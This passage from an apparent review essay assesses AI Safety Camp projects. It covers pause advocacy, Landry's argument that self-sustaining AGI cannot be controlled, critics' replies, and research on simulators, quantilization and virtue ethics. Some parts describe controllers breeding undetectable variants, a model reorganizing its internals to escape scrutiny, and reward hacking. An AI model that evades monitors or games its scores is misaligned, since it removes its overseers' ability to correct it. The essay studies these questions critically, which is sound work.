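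It is less clear that this would slow AI development. Ellen's original plan relied on court orders that would halt training. *MILD*, a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for its work on AI standards, argues that disclosure would also benefit AI companies because it would be cheap, treat all competitors fairly and protect against expensive lawsuits. It adds that disclosure would encourage a market in legally obtained data. A rich company could pay for licenses, publish its records and continue development without slowing down. Disclosure would slow it only if the licenses were very expensive or the owners refused to sell.

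According to Mir, the project grew into a submission to a consultation by the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most general AI models, and attracted interest from artists' organizations. Team members stayed in touch with people in the working groups drafting the EU's code of practice for such models. No other stop/pause project is known to have had such close contact with people writing rules. The project also received a $10,000 grant.

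The rules turned out much weaker than *MILD*. By August 2025, the European Commission had released a template for the summaries of training data that companies must publish. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that a key requirement was to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains from which a company had collected material, and that it was unclear how to calculate this. A photographer might learn that a company had copied from a popular photo site, but not whether it had copied a particular picture. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* adds that companies may withhold commercially sensitive details. The Commission merely recommended that companies let rights holders ask whether their domains were included. This voluntary mechanism somewhat resembles *MILD*'s searchable records,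 but nothing connects it to the team's submission, and the template might have been the same without them.

The project combined policy research with lobbying. Mir, who was about to start work at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels, called it a "gate into AI governance".

Less is known about the other two projects of that year. Igor Krawczuk wanted to change how companies limit what their models do. According to Pochinkov's summary, companies currently mostly block bad behaviors. Krawczuk proposed specifying the uses a product is designed for and blocking all others. The team would draft guidelines, study whether companies could check the identity of their users, and build a demonstration. This was engineering research with a regulatory use, and it suits Ellen's view that safety depends on context. Brian Penny's project was advocacy. It would promote Luddite Pro, a news website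 critical of AI companies. The site already had plenty of articles but needed readers. The project would also offer ready-made letters to Congress and the US Copyright Office, which Williams's team would have advised against. Ellen later held up Krawczuk's project as an example for new applicants, but none of the papers and grants that the camp advertised in 2025 came from either project.

### Members, liability and flyers

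The 10th edition was closer to the campaign groups than before. Four of its five announced projects were for PauseAI or Stop AI or proposed a pause outright. The fifth, Mir's, was a course on AI and the law.

Chris Gerrby's project, Growing PauseAI, used research on movements as a form of advocacy. Gerrby thought that PauseAI had no comprehensive strategy for growth and didn't know where to put its resources. The team planned to study how other movements had grown quickly and write an official guide to gaining more volunteers, donors and protesters within six to twelve months. Afterwards, the camp reported only that the team had "explored multiple avenues of scaling the PauseAI movement", and gave no membership figures. Even a rise in membership would be hard to attribute to the guide, because worry about AI was growing anyway. PauseAI could learn more by giving the guide to some national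 chapters before others and comparing their growth.

The proposal for Mir's course covered copyright, privacy, liability and the use of AI in decisions about jobs and housing. By the end of the edition, the team was concentrating on who should pay when an AI system causes harm in a high-stakes sector. As with other dangerous products, a company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. Liability gives companies little reason to worry about a disaster so large that they could never pay for it, the kind that most concerns Ellen, but it could still slow the careless release of ordinary products. The course consists of policy research and teaching for lawyers, researchers and policymakers. The camp did not report how many took it or whether any proposed a new liability rule afterward.

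The Stop AI project, which still had no lead when applications opened, had the most ambitious target. It aimed to have a million people a week see short videos about the danger of AI. Experts and celebrities would appear in some, and teachers, nurses, construction workers and other ordinary people in others. Each video would link to a regular online call, where viewers could sign up for a protest, donate, record their own video or invite three more people. The campaign would grow by itself if enough of those invited joined the call and invited others in turn.

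A team took up the cause. It made short videos and tweets about AI companies, gave presentations, and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months, talking to thousands of people. That number is plausible, since 2,000 conversations at three days a week come to about 50 a day, though many must have been brief. This was a lot of work for volunteers, and probably involved more direct contact with the public than any other project in the camp's history. But the published summary has no figures for views, attendance at the calls or new recruits, so nobody can compare the result with the million viewers a week. The team also didn't report asking people what they thought before and after a conversation, so the conversations may have made people more worried, annoyed them, or had no effect.

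The remaining two projects are missing from the results. Felix De Simone's project was to research how PauseAI should lobby outside the United States and how its volunteers should talk to strangers about AI, so it had much in common with Williams's. The other was to write a policy paper on how to use bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips to enforce a worldwide pause on training models larger than GPT-4. It had no lead when it was announced and may never have had one.

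### The plans for the 11th edition

The teams of the 11th edition were due to finish in April 2026, and so far their plans are better documented than their results.

Dr Waku's channel of short videos is advocacy, and its targets are for output. It could reach its target of 1,000 subscribers by attracting only people who already worry about AI. The volunteers did not commit to continuing it after the three months.

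In Ellen's writers' circle, each member would write their own long article about safety failures at AI companies and get comments from the others. Ellen wanted people who habitually check facts and cite sources, and who could write for readers outside the usual AI safety audience. The project is also advocacy, but readers can check the articles for accuracy.

Finn's project put Ellen's call for alliances into practice. The team would contact hundreds of people and organizations already campaigning against harms from AI, such as artists, teachers and religious leaders, and try to unite them. The team could easily count emails sent and replies received, but the project's effect would depend on whether such different groups could agree on a demand. For example, an illustrator who wants payment for training data and a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence have the same opponents,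 but a licensing deal would satisfy only the illustrator.

Petillo's treaty project combined policy research and advocacy. The team would build a system dynamics model, which represents a situation as quantities that raise or lower one another over time. For example, public concern might lead to more media coverage, which would raise concern further, while lobbying by companies would lower it. Users can change one part of the model and see how the rest responds, looking for places where a small change would have a large effect. Petillo did not assume that a treaty is the best way to reduce the danger. The model could help PauseAI find gaps in its strategy. It couldn't establish that the strategy would work, because the results would depend on how strong the team assumed each influence to be, and there has never been a pause treaty on AI to check them against.

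The second group on the homepage was mostly policy research. Joel Christoph's project was the most directly related to slowing AI down. If governments limit large training runs by requiring permits, companies may lie about how much computing power they use, and inspectors will catch only some of them. Christoph's team would simulate companies that decide how much to train and how honestly to report it, given the risk of an audit. The team would then compare auctioning the permits, giving them to existing companies, and mixing the two methods, and would produce a short paper and a checklist for regulators. Luciana Ledesma's team would design an open standard for supervising AI agents while they work, and García Toro's would produce a report on the emotional risks of chatbots, with two or three prototype remedies. Kallay's team would start by testing scorecards that rate companies on how well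 they serve the public's interests. These last three projects might make AI products safer or companies more accountable without delaying the next model.

Al Ramiah's project, which studied how the public could gain a say in the use of AI, was the only one with a plan to measure an effect on opinion. The team would draw lessons from earlier movements on car safety, net neutrality and environmental justice, and would also run survey experiments. In these experiments, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the messages. The team wanted to know which messages increase demand for responsible use of AI and which make a campaign seem secretly funded or less credible. The experiments would measure only what people say right after reading a message, which may not last or lead to action.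 Even so, the Stop AI team could have used such a test before handing out flyers for three months.

Erik Leklem, a member of Al Ramiah's team, had worked on national security and AI governance for the US government. While the project was still running, Leklem donated to AI Safety Camp's appeal for the 12th edition and wrote that the camp had been a big part of the push to leave government and work full-time on AI safety.

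## Research arguing that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Ellen's belief that nobody could keep fully autonomous AI safe comes from Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher. Ellen at first disliked the ambiguous prose and confidence of a draft by Landry but could not dismiss it. After a three-hour call and months of probing the reasoning, Ellen came to agree. AI Safety Camp first hosted the argument as a project called "AGI Inherent Non-Safety" in its 7th edition. In the 10th edition in 2025, Ellen led a team that tried to express part of the argument mathematically.

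This project is the strongest test of the camp's openness. The organizer who ran it already believed its conclusion, while several outside researchers had considered and rejected its argument. If Landry is right, much of the camp's own alignment research has an impossible goal.

### The argument

Ellen's main account is *The Control Problem* (2023), a LessWrong post whose technical reasoning Ellen credits entirely to Landry. Its argument depends heavily on how it defines AGI, control and safety. It defines AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery", which improves itself from experience and runs all the mines, chemical plants and factories that make its spare parts, with no help from people. An AI that could do most human jobs but needed people to repair its power supply would not count. Control is a loop in which the machinery detects what is happening around it, models it, simulates the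 effects of possible actions, compares those effects with what it is supposed to achieve, and corrects them. The machinery is safe if the chance that it ever kills everyone is capped at some acceptable level.

Landry's name for the feared process is "substrate-needs convergence", the substrate being the physical material of the machines. The argument runs as follows:

1. Self-sustaining machinery has a huge number of interacting parts, which it constantly replaces and changes.
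2. The effects of those parts on the outside world outgrow what any controller can model and correct.
3. Some of the uncorrected effects happen to help the parts that caused them to last longer or multiply, so those effects become more common.
4. The conditions that machinery needs are lethal to humans.

Landry and Ellen conclude that such machinery, if it persists, will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever its builders wanted. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory to alignment researchers, applies it only to machine ecosystems that can sustain themselves. But it holds that making such an ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle.

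The third premise is the least familiar. Landry's process doesn't involve a plan, whereas safety researchers often worry that an AI with almost any goal will plan to gather resources, because resources help with most goals. In a hypothetical example, some cooling units happen to dry out the air around them. Nearby machines rust less, so the factories keep using that design. If dry-air units gain 1% on the others in each generation, a design that starts as one unit in 10,000 will make up half of them after about 930 generations, or 77 years at a generation a month, even if no human or machine wants a drier planet. Landry estimates the whole process would take less than 500 years. Biological evolution took billions of years to produce a species that could cause a mass extinction, but factories can replace hardware in days or months, and code spreads much faster than genes.

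For the fourth premise, Ellen's example is the silicon chip. Making one requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, and chips run best when very cold, while people need something close to room temperature throughout their lives. The example gives the premise little support, because a furnace can be hot inside while its operators stand next to it, and finished chips work well at room temperature. Hardware can tolerate a wide range of conditions without needing them. Ellen grants that machinery could measure and control temperature locally, but answers that it would also need innumerable other conditions that no controller could track. That answer depends on the second premise.

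### How fast the interactions multiply

An example with invented numbers shows why the second premise is attractive. Suppose each part can monitor five pairs of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, so they can monitor all of them. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs but can monitor only 5,000, or about 1%.

Ellen argues along these lines that more intelligence requires more components, and that the number of ways components can affect each other and their surroundings grows faster than the number of components. The controller also consists of components, so it falls further behind as the system grows. Ellen also lists limits on each step of the control loop. Sensors miss things, small disturbances can grow chaotically into large ones, and corrections always come some time after measurements. These losses compound, so if each of the five steps handled 90% of the relevant effects (again an invented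 figure), the whole loop would handle only 59%.

Counting pairs exaggerates the difficulty, though, because most pairs of parts have nothing to do with each other. A pump in Chile doesn't noticeably affect a chip in Taiwan, and engineers use fuses, firewalls and standard connectors to keep it that way. If each of the thousand parts interacts with only six neighbors, there are 3,000 links to watch, and that number grows in proportion to the number of parts. Ellen answers that the links in a machine that rewrites itself don't stay where engineers put them, since an existing part can take on a new function by connecting to something new. Ellen compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that infects rats. Rats are vastly more capable than the parasite but can't stop it from changing their brains so that they approach the smell of cats, which then eat them and pick up the parasite.

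### Does a controller have to track everything?

Even if the second premise is true, the machinery might still be safe. A thermostat can keep a living room warm without tracking any of its roughly 10^27 air molecules. It measures temperature, a single quantity that summarizes their motion, and turns on a heater strong enough to outweigh the drafts, whether the cold came from a window or a door. In general, a controller can keep a few important quantities within bounds with almost no information about anything else, as long as it detects departures in time and can push back hard enough.

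Ellen recognizes in *The Control Problem* that the question is whether the possible extent of control exceeds the necessary extent. But nearly all of the paper's subsequent reasoning is about how limited the possible extent is, and the paper doesn't estimate how much control would be enough.

The best reply to Ellen is that human survival depends on many quantities, and nobody has a full list of them. A thermostat, for example, doesn't detect carbon monoxide. Monitoring people's health would partly solve this problem, because their health would reflect harms that nobody had thought to measure. But it would fail for a poison that takes thirty years to show its effects, or for damage that is irreversible by the time anyone sees it.

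The protection of the ozone layer is a real example of control without complete tracking. Scientists noticed that certain industrial chemicals were thinning the layer, governments restricted them, and the layer has begun to recover. But the people who made those decisions needed the ozone layer themselves. Ellen made a similar point on LessWrong. A critic had observed that failures in an automated chip factory don't pile up until everyone is dead, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. Ellen replied that the factory also depends on an economy of human workers and suppliers, who would stop cooperating if it harmed them too much. Machinery that needed no humans would lose that constraint, leaving only its built-in controls.

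This is the strongest part of the case, and it holds even if you reject the rest. It shows that a real protection would disappear, but not that the built-in controls would fail.

The controls also don't have to catch every case, as long as they correct changes faster than the changes spread. The cooling units, for example, gain 1% in each generation, so a controller that finds and removes 2% of them per generation will make them slowly die out, even though it misses 98% each time. Ellen objects that removing the detectable variants leaves the undetectable ones to spread, so the controller in effect breeds machinery that can evade it. That is a real danger, but a change big enough to kill everybody should become detectable at some point, though it is unclear how much time would then be left to correct it.

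Ellen makes a weaker claim, that nobody can guarantee a ceiling on the risk of extinction, and a stronger one, that the risk approaches certainty in the long run. The stronger claim can be true without being very alarming, because a constant risk of one in a million per year makes extinction certain over infinite time but amounts to only 0.05% over 500 years. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never exceed 2%. The argument is therefore incomplete without a rate. Landry's figure of 500 years implies one, while Ellen gives reasons to expect the process to be fast but doesn't calculate how fast.

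In *Designing for perpetual control* (2025), Ellen acknowledges that nobody is trying to build a machine that stays under control forever, but argues that the longer people want to be safe, the more their problem resembles building one. Ellen also thinks the weaker claim is reason enough never to build AGI, because new technology has many more ways to destroy what people depend on than to support it. This is a judgment about who should bear the burden of proof, and a person could accept it without believing anything about substrates.

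### The hashiness model

Landry had written out the reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and a private analytical language, which other researchers could not check. In the plan for the 10th edition, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, Ellen wrote that nobody had yet constructed a mathematical theorem from it, and that the team would try to. Anders Sandberg, formerly of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was the research lead, Landry supervised, and Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu were the other members. The model came out of the fifth of a series of conversations between Landry and Sandberg, and Ellen wrote that it took eight hours to convey clearly.

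The name refers to hash functions like those in *MILD*, in which the smallest change to the input scrambles the whole output. Sandberg suggested studying functions whose inputs and outputs are strings of zeros and ones. One function represents the AGI, and another represents the control system meant to keep the AGI's output acceptable. Researchers can vary how complex the AGI function is, measured by the number of elementary logical operations needed to compute it, and how "hashy" it is, meaning how thoroughly it mixes information. The aim is to find out how much harder control becomes as both increase.

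In an invented example, a function copies the first binary digit of its input, so a controller that wants a 1 can set that digit to 1. If the function is instead perfectly hashy and its output has 20 binary digits, the controller has to guess, and needs about a million tries to hit one particular output. With 30 digits, it needs about a billion, and growth this fast would make control hopeless.

But the controller rarely needs one particular output. If half of all outputs are safe, it finds a safe one in two tries on average, however long the string. So the difficulty depends on how rare safe outcomes are as well as on the mixing. Ellen has named both as assumptions of the model. The difficulty also depends on whether the controller can test an action before taking it. If it can't, and each step has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is about one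 in 23,000.

That last case is closest to what Landry fears. But it treats each step as an independent random draw, and engineers generally build machines so that a small change has a small effect, which is the opposite of hashy. A theorem about the model could show that hashy systems take a lot of resources to control, but whether a real AGI in a real environment would be that hashy is an empirical question.

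One critic who read a proposal for the collaboration expected it to prove something like Rice's theorem, which would be only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way, but engineers can still build particular programs that they can verify. Ellen replied that such theorems show at least some limits to control, and that the hashiness model would rest on conservative assumptions.

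Ellen had promised at least one draft paper by April 2025, with a formal version of the model and any proof the team could derive. In the camp's published results, the team called its work "a first, exploratory step" toward learning which parameters matter for controlling an agent and how quickly the necessary resources grow with them. The team mentioned no theorem in the summary and ended it by asking whether to expect linear growth, exponential growth or an abrupt jump.

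Those are good questions, but the second premise already assumes an answer to them. A controller can keep up by growing along with the system if the resources needed for control grow linearly, but soon falls behind if they grow exponentially. An abrupt jump would mean that control is feasible up to some threshold, which would be a reason to stay below it. A small team's three months of part-time work neither confirmed Landry's argument nor counts against it. Even complete success would have left the third and fourth premises for later, since Ellen planned to add the convergence on extinction in a further project.

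In the plan, Ellen frankly asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and to trust that the effort would be worthwhile, although she could not offer good evidence of that in advance. This gave them what they needed to decide for themselves, but it probably also put off the skeptics who would have been most useful to the team.

### Objections from other researchers

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, commented on an overview essay by Landry after what he described as a light reading. The essay compared its method to famous results in mathematics, but Christiano found no mathematics in it that would support the conclusion, only repeated allusions to limits on prediction and engineering. He thought most scientists would probably dismiss it as crankery. He agreed that the long-term effects of an AI are hard to analyze, but pointed out that the same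 is true of having a child, which people consider acceptable, and that the essay gave no steps that would distinguish the two cases.

Ellen answered the comparison by saying that a child grows to adult size and needs the same conditions as other people, while AGI could keep expanding and needs different ones. This distinguishes the two, but it relies on the fourth premise, so it can persuade only someone who accepts that premise. Ellen also protested that an outline of Gödel's incompleteness proof would have sounded just as unbelievable to mathematicians of the time. That may be so, but Gödel gave them a proof they could check. Ellen and Landry have since stopped calling their argument a "proof" and call it "formal reasoning", and Ellen has conceded that some of the early posts were too unpolished to share.

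Lucius Bushnaq discussed the argument with Ellen and Landry while taking part in AI Safety Camp's 6th edition. By Ellen's account, Bushnaq held that a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to control any of its effects that evolution could act on. Bushnaq later wrote that the arguments were not convincing "at all", and that neither Bushnaq nor the AI researcher Quintin Pope had been able to get through to Ellen. Ellen answered with the growth claim, that evolution can select among far more effects than a controller can handle. But Ellen also has to show that some of the uncontrolled effects would build up to something lethal, which does not follow from there being more of them. Despite this disagreement, Bushnaq has given money to the camp more than once.

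Pope's published objections are to evolutionary reasoning about AI in general. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope disputes that human evolution is a useful guide to how AI training will go. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. In a separate comment, Pope argued that "white-box" optimization, in which developers adjust a system's internals directly, gives them much better control than "black-box" methods, in which they can't, even if they don't understand how the system works.

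The first point does little to weaken Landry's argument, which doesn't use evolution as an analogy. Landry claims that machines which replace and copy their own parts will literally undergo selection, which might go faster if what they learn survives them. The second point is a bigger problem, because it suggests that designers have a tool more powerful than selection. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* (2025), Ellen accepts that evolution is a crude algorithm but argues that it acts through every physical interaction, while a designed algorithm acts only through the computations inside the machine. The disagreement is therefore over whether a precise process with a narrow reach can overcome a crude one that acts everywhere. Ellen also found Pope's counterarguments in their exchange shaky, because Pope treated AGI as a set of agents that someone could keep track of.

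A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen's shorter version of the argument, proposed specific defenses. An AI could use checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed, and its copies could inspect one another and shut down any that had become corrupted. It could also put most of its industry on uninhabited planets. The commenter stressed that the impossibility claim fails if even one such defense works.

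Ellen replied that techniques for catching flipped bits don't carry over to vaguer faults, such as a neural network's hallucinations or unexpected interactions between factories.

The definition of AGI supports Ellen's argument here, because machinery that learns must change. A checksum can verify that a program hasn't changed, and exact copying leaves no variation for selection to act on, but no checksum can verify that newly learned code is safe. The AI would need a fixed overseer that can judge unfamiliar code. Whether anyone can build one is an open problem in alignment research, and Landry's argument doesn't settle it.

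The longest exchange took place under *The Control Problem*. A commenter liked the idea that machines' physical needs might matter more in the long run than their original goals, but thought Ellen spoiled it by claiming logical impossibility. The commenter argued that people resist dangerous incentives all the time, and that whole societies sometimes do so for generations, as India's Hindus have by refusing to eat cows. A superhuman AI might be so robust that its values would not fail even over geological timescales. The commenter added that machines had the rest of the solar system for living space.

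Ellen answered that a population under selection doesn't decide anything collectively, so some machines would always stay on Earth, just as some members of an invasive species would stay in Australia even if others moved to another island. Ellen rejected the comparison with people because AGI would run on hardware that needs conditions humans could not survive. When the commenter suggested that the argument showed practical impossibility at most, Ellen replied that this would still justify doing everything possible to restrict AI development. That is reasonable, but practical impossibility is a much weaker claim, because what is impossible in practice can become possible as methods improve.

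Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Ellen often quotes, has argued that researchers should find out whether the control problem is solvable before investing in solutions. In *Is AI Alignment Impossible?*, a LessWrong discussion of his work, one respondent suggested that the kinds of control he describes might be impossible, but that people could still build AI that makes the future much better than it would otherwise have been.

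Ellen has continued to make this argument since the 10th edition ended. Ellen's LessWrong profile, under the name Remmelt, still directs readers to the 2023 post for an explanation of why AGI could not be controlled well enough to stay safe.

### What the grants show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made two grants for this work, of $170,000 and $135,000. The $305,000 total is more than a fifth of the $1.4 million that AI Safety Camp says its projects later received, and more than seven times what the organizers said they needed to run the 11th edition.

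The grants show that the argument had serious backing outside the camp, and they paid for an attempt to make it checkable, but they don't show that the funder believed it. Someone who gave Landry a 5% chance of being right could sensibly pay for a closer look, because the answer would affect how everyone else in the field should spend their time and money. Ellen made the same case in 2023, arguing that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had bet tens of millions of dollars on the control problem being solvable and might hedge with a few million on the possibility that it isn't.

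Ellen has also cited the first grant and Sandberg's involvement as social proof for readers who wanted some, but warned in the same reply that prestige is easy to game. In describing the project, Sandberg calls uncontrollability a "thesis" and proposes the toy model as a way to analyze it better. A researcher would write this about a claim worth testing, whether or not they believed it.

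## Other unconventional research and the case for admitting it

Unlike Landry's work, most of AI Safety Camp's other unconventional projects assumed that people could make advanced AI safe, and looked for ways to do so that few funded groups were trying. A more selective program might have declined several of them, though for most there is no record of how a stricter reviewer judged the same proposal.

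### Language models as simulators

In the 10th edition, Petillo led a team that asked what kind of thing a language model is. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, the first in the team's series of posts, compares three answers. A tool does what its user asks, so any danger comes from the user. An agent pursues goals, and the shortest good description of its behavior lists the outcomes it tries to bring about. A simulator follows the patterns of another system, as a weather model follows the atmosphere, and has no preference about the outcome. The team thinks a language model that has only learned to predict text is mostly a simulator. It can produce characters who want things, because people in its training text want things, but those wants belong to the characters and not to the model.

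The team illustrates the difference with chess. Engineers could train one network to imitate grandmasters and reward another for winning. Both would play to win, but in a position where a grandmaster would probably blunder, the imitator would blunder too, while the other network would look for the best move. Companies now also train their language models with rewards, and the team argues that this makes the models behave more like the second network, as agents that use a simulator.

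*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* concludes that agents have a high potential for misalignment and simulators a mild to moderate one, while tools move the danger elsewhere. Systems that mix these types are harder to judge. If this is right, the risk from a model depends a good deal on how much of its ability comes from imitation and how much from rewards.

One reader objected that people are agents, so a model trained on human text simulates agents, and the two categories aren't alternatives. The team agreed that something can be both, but replied that a system can act like an agent without simulating one. After reading more of the series, the reader concluded that the dispute was mostly about terminology. That is awkward for the project, because it suggests that the theory predicted little that an informed reader didn't already expect.

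The team saw the problem. Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025), in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, admit that the work might seem "rather...unscientific", since it has no mathematics or data. They distinguish a theory's big predictions, which matter but are hard to observe, from its small ones, which matter little but are easy to test. They offer three big predictions:

- AI based on language models is less likely to pursue alien goals relentlessly than people who think of it as an agent assume.
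- Misuse and poor steering may be even bigger problems than people imagined.
- Both of these depend on the training method, so relentless goal-seekers could become the main worry again.

For small predictions, they write only that "further research is needed", so by their own standard the theory was not yet ready for testing. The chess example suggests a first test. Given a text whose author keeps making the same mistake, a pure simulator should keep making it too. Researchers could show such a text to a model before and after reward training and count how often each version repeats the mistake.

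### Optimizing less

Two teams, two years apart, worked on soft optimization, the approach that Heitzig's proposed agents also take. This approach limits how hard an AI pushes for a high score, because the score only approximates what people want. Suppose ten plans are each worth 5 points, and the AI's estimate for each is randomly one point too high or too low. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will almost certainly be 6, so an AI that chooses the plan with the highest estimate will almost certainly overestimate its value. This is one form of Goodhart's law, and it does more damage when the errors are larger and the AI can search through more plans.

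Jeremy Gillen's team in the 8th edition set out to study variants of a known remedy, but according to the 2023 *AISC team report*, the members spent most of their time on the philosophy of agents and on toy examples. They argued that an agent with accurate beliefs about the errors in its score can safely maximize, because it will already have discounted any score that looks too good. In some of their examples, the best option had a moderate score, because the highest scores carried almost no information about true value. But real agents can't have such accurate beliefs, and wrong ones bring the problem back. The team wrote that it had not completely resolved its confusion about what the right beliefs would be. The researcher Abram Demski had already made much of the same argument.

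A grantmaker looking for results in 2023 would have found little. But Benjamin Kolb, a member of that team, came back to lead a project in the 10th edition, and Kolb's proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, credits the earlier project as its inspiration. It returned to the original remedy, quantilization, an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving that is usually harmless, such as that of a language model before reward training. It considers what the reference policy might do, discards everything that scores below a threshold, and picks from the rest in proportion to how likely each option was to begin with. If p(τ) is the probability of behavior τ under the reference policy, r is its score and β is the threshold, a behavior that passes the threshold gets the new probability

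p(τ | r ≥ β) = p(τ) / p(r ≥ β).

If the threshold keeps the top 10%, the formula divides by 0.1, so no behavior becomes more than ten times as likely as before. For example, if one in 1,000 summaries that a model might write is nonsense that the scoring system mistakenly gives top marks, a maximizer will always choose the nonsense, while the quantilizer will choose it one time in 100.

Most developers instead penalize the model for moving away from the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from people's preferences, describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard. The best policy under it multiplies each behavior's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the behavior's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If the nonsense scores 20 points more than everything else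 and λ is 1, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the model will write nonsense practically every time. Raising λ to 10 cuts the chance of nonsense to below 1%. But a summary that really is one point better than another then becomes only about 11% more likely, so the model learns little from the scores. The quantilizer avoids this problem because it ignores how far a score exceeds the threshold.

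Kolb's team built practical versions of quantilization and compared them with the penalty method in two setups, one with an agent that acts over many steps and one with a language model. According to AI Safety Camp, quantilization did better in both. The summary doesn't give the size of the advantage. The team also had trouble finding tasks with a fitting reference policy and settled on one of each kind, so the method may not help where no harmless starting point exists. Still, this was a positive result on a problem that affects ordinary AI training, and it followed from a project that had ended in confusion. (Kolb was writing a master's thesis on closely related methods, and might have run the experiments anyway.)

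### Structures made on demand

Autostructures is harder to assess. Sahil Kulshrestha, who goes by Sahil, co-led it in the 10th edition, and it ran again in the 11th. Its premise is that people have been able to spread an idea widely only by giving it a fixed form. To write to a thousand applicants, for instance, they make a template and fill in the names. *Autostructures*, the call for volunteers for the 11th edition, points out that AI could now write each applicant a separate message without a shared template, though the leads add that doing so would not be a good thing. In another example, someone wants to put a line over words in a shared document, but nobody else's software has that style. AI could create the style for that person and show colleagues an underline instead.

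The leads want to treat theories the same way. Researchers normally try to agree on one formal definition of a concept such as deception or power. In what the project calls "live theory", they would instead share informal insights, and AI would turn these into a formal version suited to each situation.

The idea addresses a real difficulty, because these concepts are hard to define. But a fixed definition also lets two researchers check that they mean the same thing. If AI translates between their private versions, it may make a mistake that neither of them notices. Such a mistake is harmless if it only misplaces an underline, but a slight change to the definition of deception could make a safety test worthless. Researchers using the method would also have to trust an AI's interpretation, in a field that exists because people aren't sure they can trust AI.

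The 10th edition's volunteers first designed interfaces and then split into four groups. One worked on extracting formal structure from conversations, and the others on combining formal models, modifying them and sharing them with a community. The call for the next year described the outcome as "a smashing success", with a dozen volunteers, ten prototypes and a paid three-month fellowship for graduates of the project. Sahil's group, Groundless, counts about 20 people and eight prototypes for the first phase alone, while the camp's list has 12 members and four leaders. These figures don't show whether the prototypes helped any researcher understand anything. Sahil, in *[AI Safety Workshop @ EA Hotel] Autostructures*, asked for $17,815 for a related workshop and raised $8,555.

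A reader of the call could not tell whether Autostructures was a scholarship, a fellowship or an internship, and asked for five to ten words of explanation. One of the leads added the word "volunteer" and pointed to the relevant sections and links, but the reader replied that finding out the basics still took too much work. This matters because applicants to the camp have to judge the projects for themselves. The call also says that anyone who got through the document, even with many questions and confusions, will love the project. This is a good way to recruit enthusiasts, but it is unlikely to bring in someone who will point out that an idea doesn't work.

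Groundless (2025) advertised two sister projects alongside Autostructures, including Farr's, on the worry that AI could move to architectures on which current inspection methods fail. "Substrate" here means roughly the form in which an AI system is built and runs, whereas Landry uses it only for the physical material. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* extends the worry to a model that reorganizes its internal workings to escape scrutiny, and to groups of models that are individually harmless but cause harm together. It aims to cover all of these with one concept, which the text calls "provisionally defined". A concept that broad may not help an engineer decide what to do differently in each case. Farr began the work in a camp project in 2024 and later applied for an extension at MATS, a selective program.

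The other sister project, AI 2037, explored the claim that AI will keep struggling to stay coherent in thought and action, as it does when it makes things up, even as it becomes more intelligent. Its volunteers were to make specific bets and forecasts and review the counter-arguments. Forecasts can be proved wrong, so this plan is a sensible way to test such an unusual claim.

### Wisdom and virtue

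Leong's project on wise AI advisors, in the 10th edition, began as a plan to train AI to imitate wise people. During the camp, Leong decided that this was too narrow and that it would be better to develop the whole topic as a subfield of AI safety. The team argued that AI may speed up its own development, in which case people's capabilities could grow faster than their ability to handle them unless wisdom grows too. It then proposed next steps for research. The team did not build an advisor, so whether AI can give wise advice remained open. Leong still found the edition valuable because team members suggested useful reading and new ideas, and the weekly meetings provided discipline. Leong later received a fellowship in technical governance, but told AI Safety Camp's donors that there was no way of knowing how much the project had contributed to it.

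Masaharu Mizumoto's team wanted to base AI safety on virtue ethics. Most current approaches give a model rules about which actions are allowed. The team instead wanted to build an AI with the character of an ideally virtuous person, and argued that this would be simpler and more effective.

The members surveyed people's moral judgments and generated more than 1,000 moral dilemmas. They also asked language models to judge cases of reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating. The models generally judged the cheating more harshly when asked how virtuous it was than when asked whether it was morally correct. The team concluded that leading models distinguish virtue from moral correctness, and that a virtue score should therefore be more effective for building ethical AI.

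The first conclusion is reasonable if the difference is reliable. The second needs another experiment, because a model that recognizes cheating as a vice may cheat anyway. The team planned to train a model on its data and test how the model's behavior changed. But the team's summary already stated that the approach should be adopted "to prevent the ultimate X-risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. A stricter organizer might have asked for the experiment first.

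Some teams found faults in their own starting ideas. Before the 8th edition, Paul Bricman had tried to make a language model more rational by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. In that edition, Bricman's team examined whether winning such debates has much to do with truth and, according to AI Safety Camp, uncovered fundamental problems with the plan. Kralisch, who was not yet an organizer, led a team in the same edition that studied the "positive attractors" framework. The team thought it might contain solutions to alignment but could also encourage less safe research, and advised against promoting it as a major framework until researchers worked more carefully. Such results save other people time if they hear about them. In the 10th edition, a team compared brain recordings with the internal activity of GPT-2, an early language model, and found small correlations that need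 further experiments to confirm, a result that helps others much less.

### Two projects that attracted funding

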